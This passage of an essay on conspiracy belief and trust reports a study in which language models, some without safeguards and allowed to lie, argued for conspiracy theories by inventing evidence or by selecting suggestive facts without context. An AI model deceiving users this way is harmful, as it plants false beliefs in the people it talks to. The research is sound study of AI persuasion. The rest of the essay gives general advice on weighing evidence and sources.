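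The later effects were mixed. Two months after the first attack on Trump, a second gunman was found near him. Participants who had had the conversation were about half as likely to say that only a select few would ever know the truth about this second incident. After the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants about a later attack on a Mormon church in Michigan. They found no significant effect on belief in a conspiracy there, although participants scored about three points lower on conspiracy beliefs in general.

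### When the AI system argues for the theory

The trials so far used conspiracy theories that were mostly false and a model that argued against them. Lower belief then means greater accuracy, but it does not show that people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. To test this, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model that was allowed to lie then argued either for or against the theory.

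In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief in a theory by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The two effects did not differ significantly. Ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions. People who heard the case for a theory rated the arguments as stronger and more informative than people who heard the case against one did, and their trust in AI rose more.

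One participant rated their belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour at 49 out of 100. The rating rose to 99 after a conversation in which the model invented evidence, then fell to 10 after a second conversation corrected the false claims. Anyone whose beliefs can move that far twice in one sitting has good reason to practise what Scott Alexander calls epistemic learned helplessness, which means refusing to be persuaded by arguments.

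Arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguing in favour, and corrections left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11. In some of the conversations, the model argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16, but GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points.

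A rule against lying doesn't remove the danger. Conversations in which nearly every claim was accurate still raised belief, because the model, like a propagandist who shares only real studies, selected suggestive facts and left out their context.

Conversations with chatbots are therefore a good way to deliver evidence, but they do little to make someone hard to manipulate. They protect people when someone honest has chosen the model and its instructions. In the trials, the researchers chose both and paid people to take part. Outside a trial, a person who distrusts universities can choose a chatbot that agrees with him, and the results give no reason to think he would notice if it misled him.

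### Rules without trials

Some advice follows from the arguments about distrust, but nobody seems to have tested it by teaching it to one group of people and comparing them with another. The most basic rule is to keep the accepted view until there is a specific reason to give it up. Bertrand Russell proposed something like this in 1928. He said that when experts agree, nobody can be certain of the opposite opinion, and that when they disagree, a non-expert can't be certain of any opinion. When they all think there isn't enough evidence, he said, ordinary people would do well to suspend judgement.

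Under Russell's version of the rule, people only have to give up certainty, so they can still investigate an accepted view and overturn it. Russell also specifies whose acceptance counts. This matters inside an echo chamber, where the accepted view is the leader's and a member who kept it as the default would never leave. Experts can be wrong, or afraid to speak in a dictatorship, so the rule does the most harm where official claims are least reliable.

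Doubting one claim at a time lets a person respond to a mistake without rejecting everything else. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 90% chance that her health ministry is careful and right 95% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is careless and right 60% of the time. If she catches it in an error, Bayes's rule lowers the chance that it is careful to about 53%, but she should still expect its next statement to be right about 79% of the time. The error should change her mind less if she heard of it because newspapers report errors and ignore correct statements. If she has proof that the ministry lied, she should also doubt other claims that the same people had reason to lie about.

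People also need to count independent sources instead of articles, and evidence suggests they find this hard. Sami Yousif and colleagues (2019) had people read several articles that supported an economic prediction. Participants were about as confident when all the articles relied on one expert as when each relied on a different one. Readers can correct for this by checking how each article's author knows the claim and counting articles that lead back to the same person as one source. This takes time, and separate sources can still share a mistake, as military intelligence agencies sometimes do when they read the same defectors' reports.

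Asking who gains is an old rule, which Cicero attributed to a Roman judge, and conspiracy theorists are very fond of it. Almost every event benefits someone, so a motive is poor evidence that a person caused it. The question is more useful for judging statements. A drug company would praise its drug whether or not it worked, so its praise is weak evidence, while an admission that harms the speaker is much stronger. The tobacco executive's memo about doubt is convincing partly because he had no reason to make it up. People also need to ask who gains when they listen to outsiders they like, who may be selling supplements or, like the invented financier behind Tenet Media, hiding who pays.

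The last rule is to delay drastic action, such as giving away savings, cutting off one's family or moving in with a group. Delay protects people whose beliefs are already wrong, which no rule about evidence can do. Most true claims will still be true in a month, so people have reason to suspect a recruiter or swindler who won't wait that long. American law applies the same idea to some sales made at the customer's home, giving the buyer three business days to cancel. But most sellers surveyed by the law professor Jeff Sovern said that buyers rarely cancel, perhaps because people who have just committed themselves look for reasons to be pleased.

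Waiting for better evidence can also be fatal. A Jewish family in Vienna in 1938 that waited before leaving might have lost its chance to get out. It makes sense to wait longest before taking steps that can't be undone and to take easy ones at once, such as renewing a passport or asking an old friend for advice.
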